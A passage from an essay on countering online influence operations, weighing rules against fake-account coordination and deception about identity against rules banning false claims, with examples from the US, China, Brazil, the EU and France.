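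AI makes it easier to vary the wording of posts, but operators still leave traces. In the related "Tech and Tariffs" network, OpenAI found accounts that were all created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and quoted the same post within hours of each other. X had apparently suspended them without OpenAI's help. An FBI task force could have added intelligence about who employed the operators, which neither OpenAI nor X could easily get.

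### When countering manipulation becomes censorship

Many Americans sincerely believe that data centres raise their bills. A law against "harmful" claims on the subject would silence them along with the fake accounts. A law against false claims would need someone to decide what is false, often before the facts are clear and sometimes when the government has an interest in the answer. American courts allow few such laws. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because false speech doesn't lose constitutional protection merely by being false.

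China accepts the danger of suppressing true information, which the United States tries to avoid. Its rules prohibit categories of content, its platforms remove posts quickly, and people can go to prison for spreading certain false reports. Supporters can fairly argue that this stops some frauds and panics before they spread, and that people can die in a disaster while officials wait for proof. But police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang for spreading rumours when he had warned of a real epidemic. The state can also use these powers to protect its own false stories.

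Democracies can target deception about who is speaking and coordination through fake accounts. Such a rule would apply to 500 fake American personas whether they praised or attacked data centres. It would have to allow pseudonyms, which protect dissidents, and let real activists agree to post at the same time.

This approach can also go wrong. Meta restricted accounts belonging to Brazil's president during the 2026 election, and its automated systems kept organisers of American "No Kings" protests from reaching their followers. Meta denied taking sides in Brazil, but EU DisinfoLab argues that companies blame "technical incidents" to evade responsibility. Official warnings can contribute to mistakes too. In 2020, after officials warned platforms to expect foreign leaks of hacked material, Twitter blocked a newspaper's story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. The laptop was genuine,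 and prosecutors later used it as evidence in court.

Critics of the DSA fear that large fines for vaguely defined risks will push platforms to remove lawful posts. The Trump administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States over this complaint. The complaint has some merit, because a platform can measure the cost of a fine more easily than the value of a post it removes. Regulation can also spread from deception to content. In France, the media regulator Arcom plans to make leading online creators follow television's political balance rules during the 2027 presidential election, even though these creators aren't hiding who they are.

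Other critics object that rules against deception do too little. The rules don't stop a famous person from spreading a falsehood under his own name, and they can be enforced only after someone has traced the accounts, which may be too late in an election or a military crisis.

Even so, these rules seem safer than rules against falsehood. Investigators can check whether a supposed American mother is really an office worker in China without judging her opinion of data centres. They will sometimes be wrong, so platforms should have to give reasons, hear appeals and let outside researchers examine the evidence. Dissidents need more direct protection from threats, forged court documents and people posing as immigration officers. Police can pursue these under ordinary criminal law, whether or not they involve AI.
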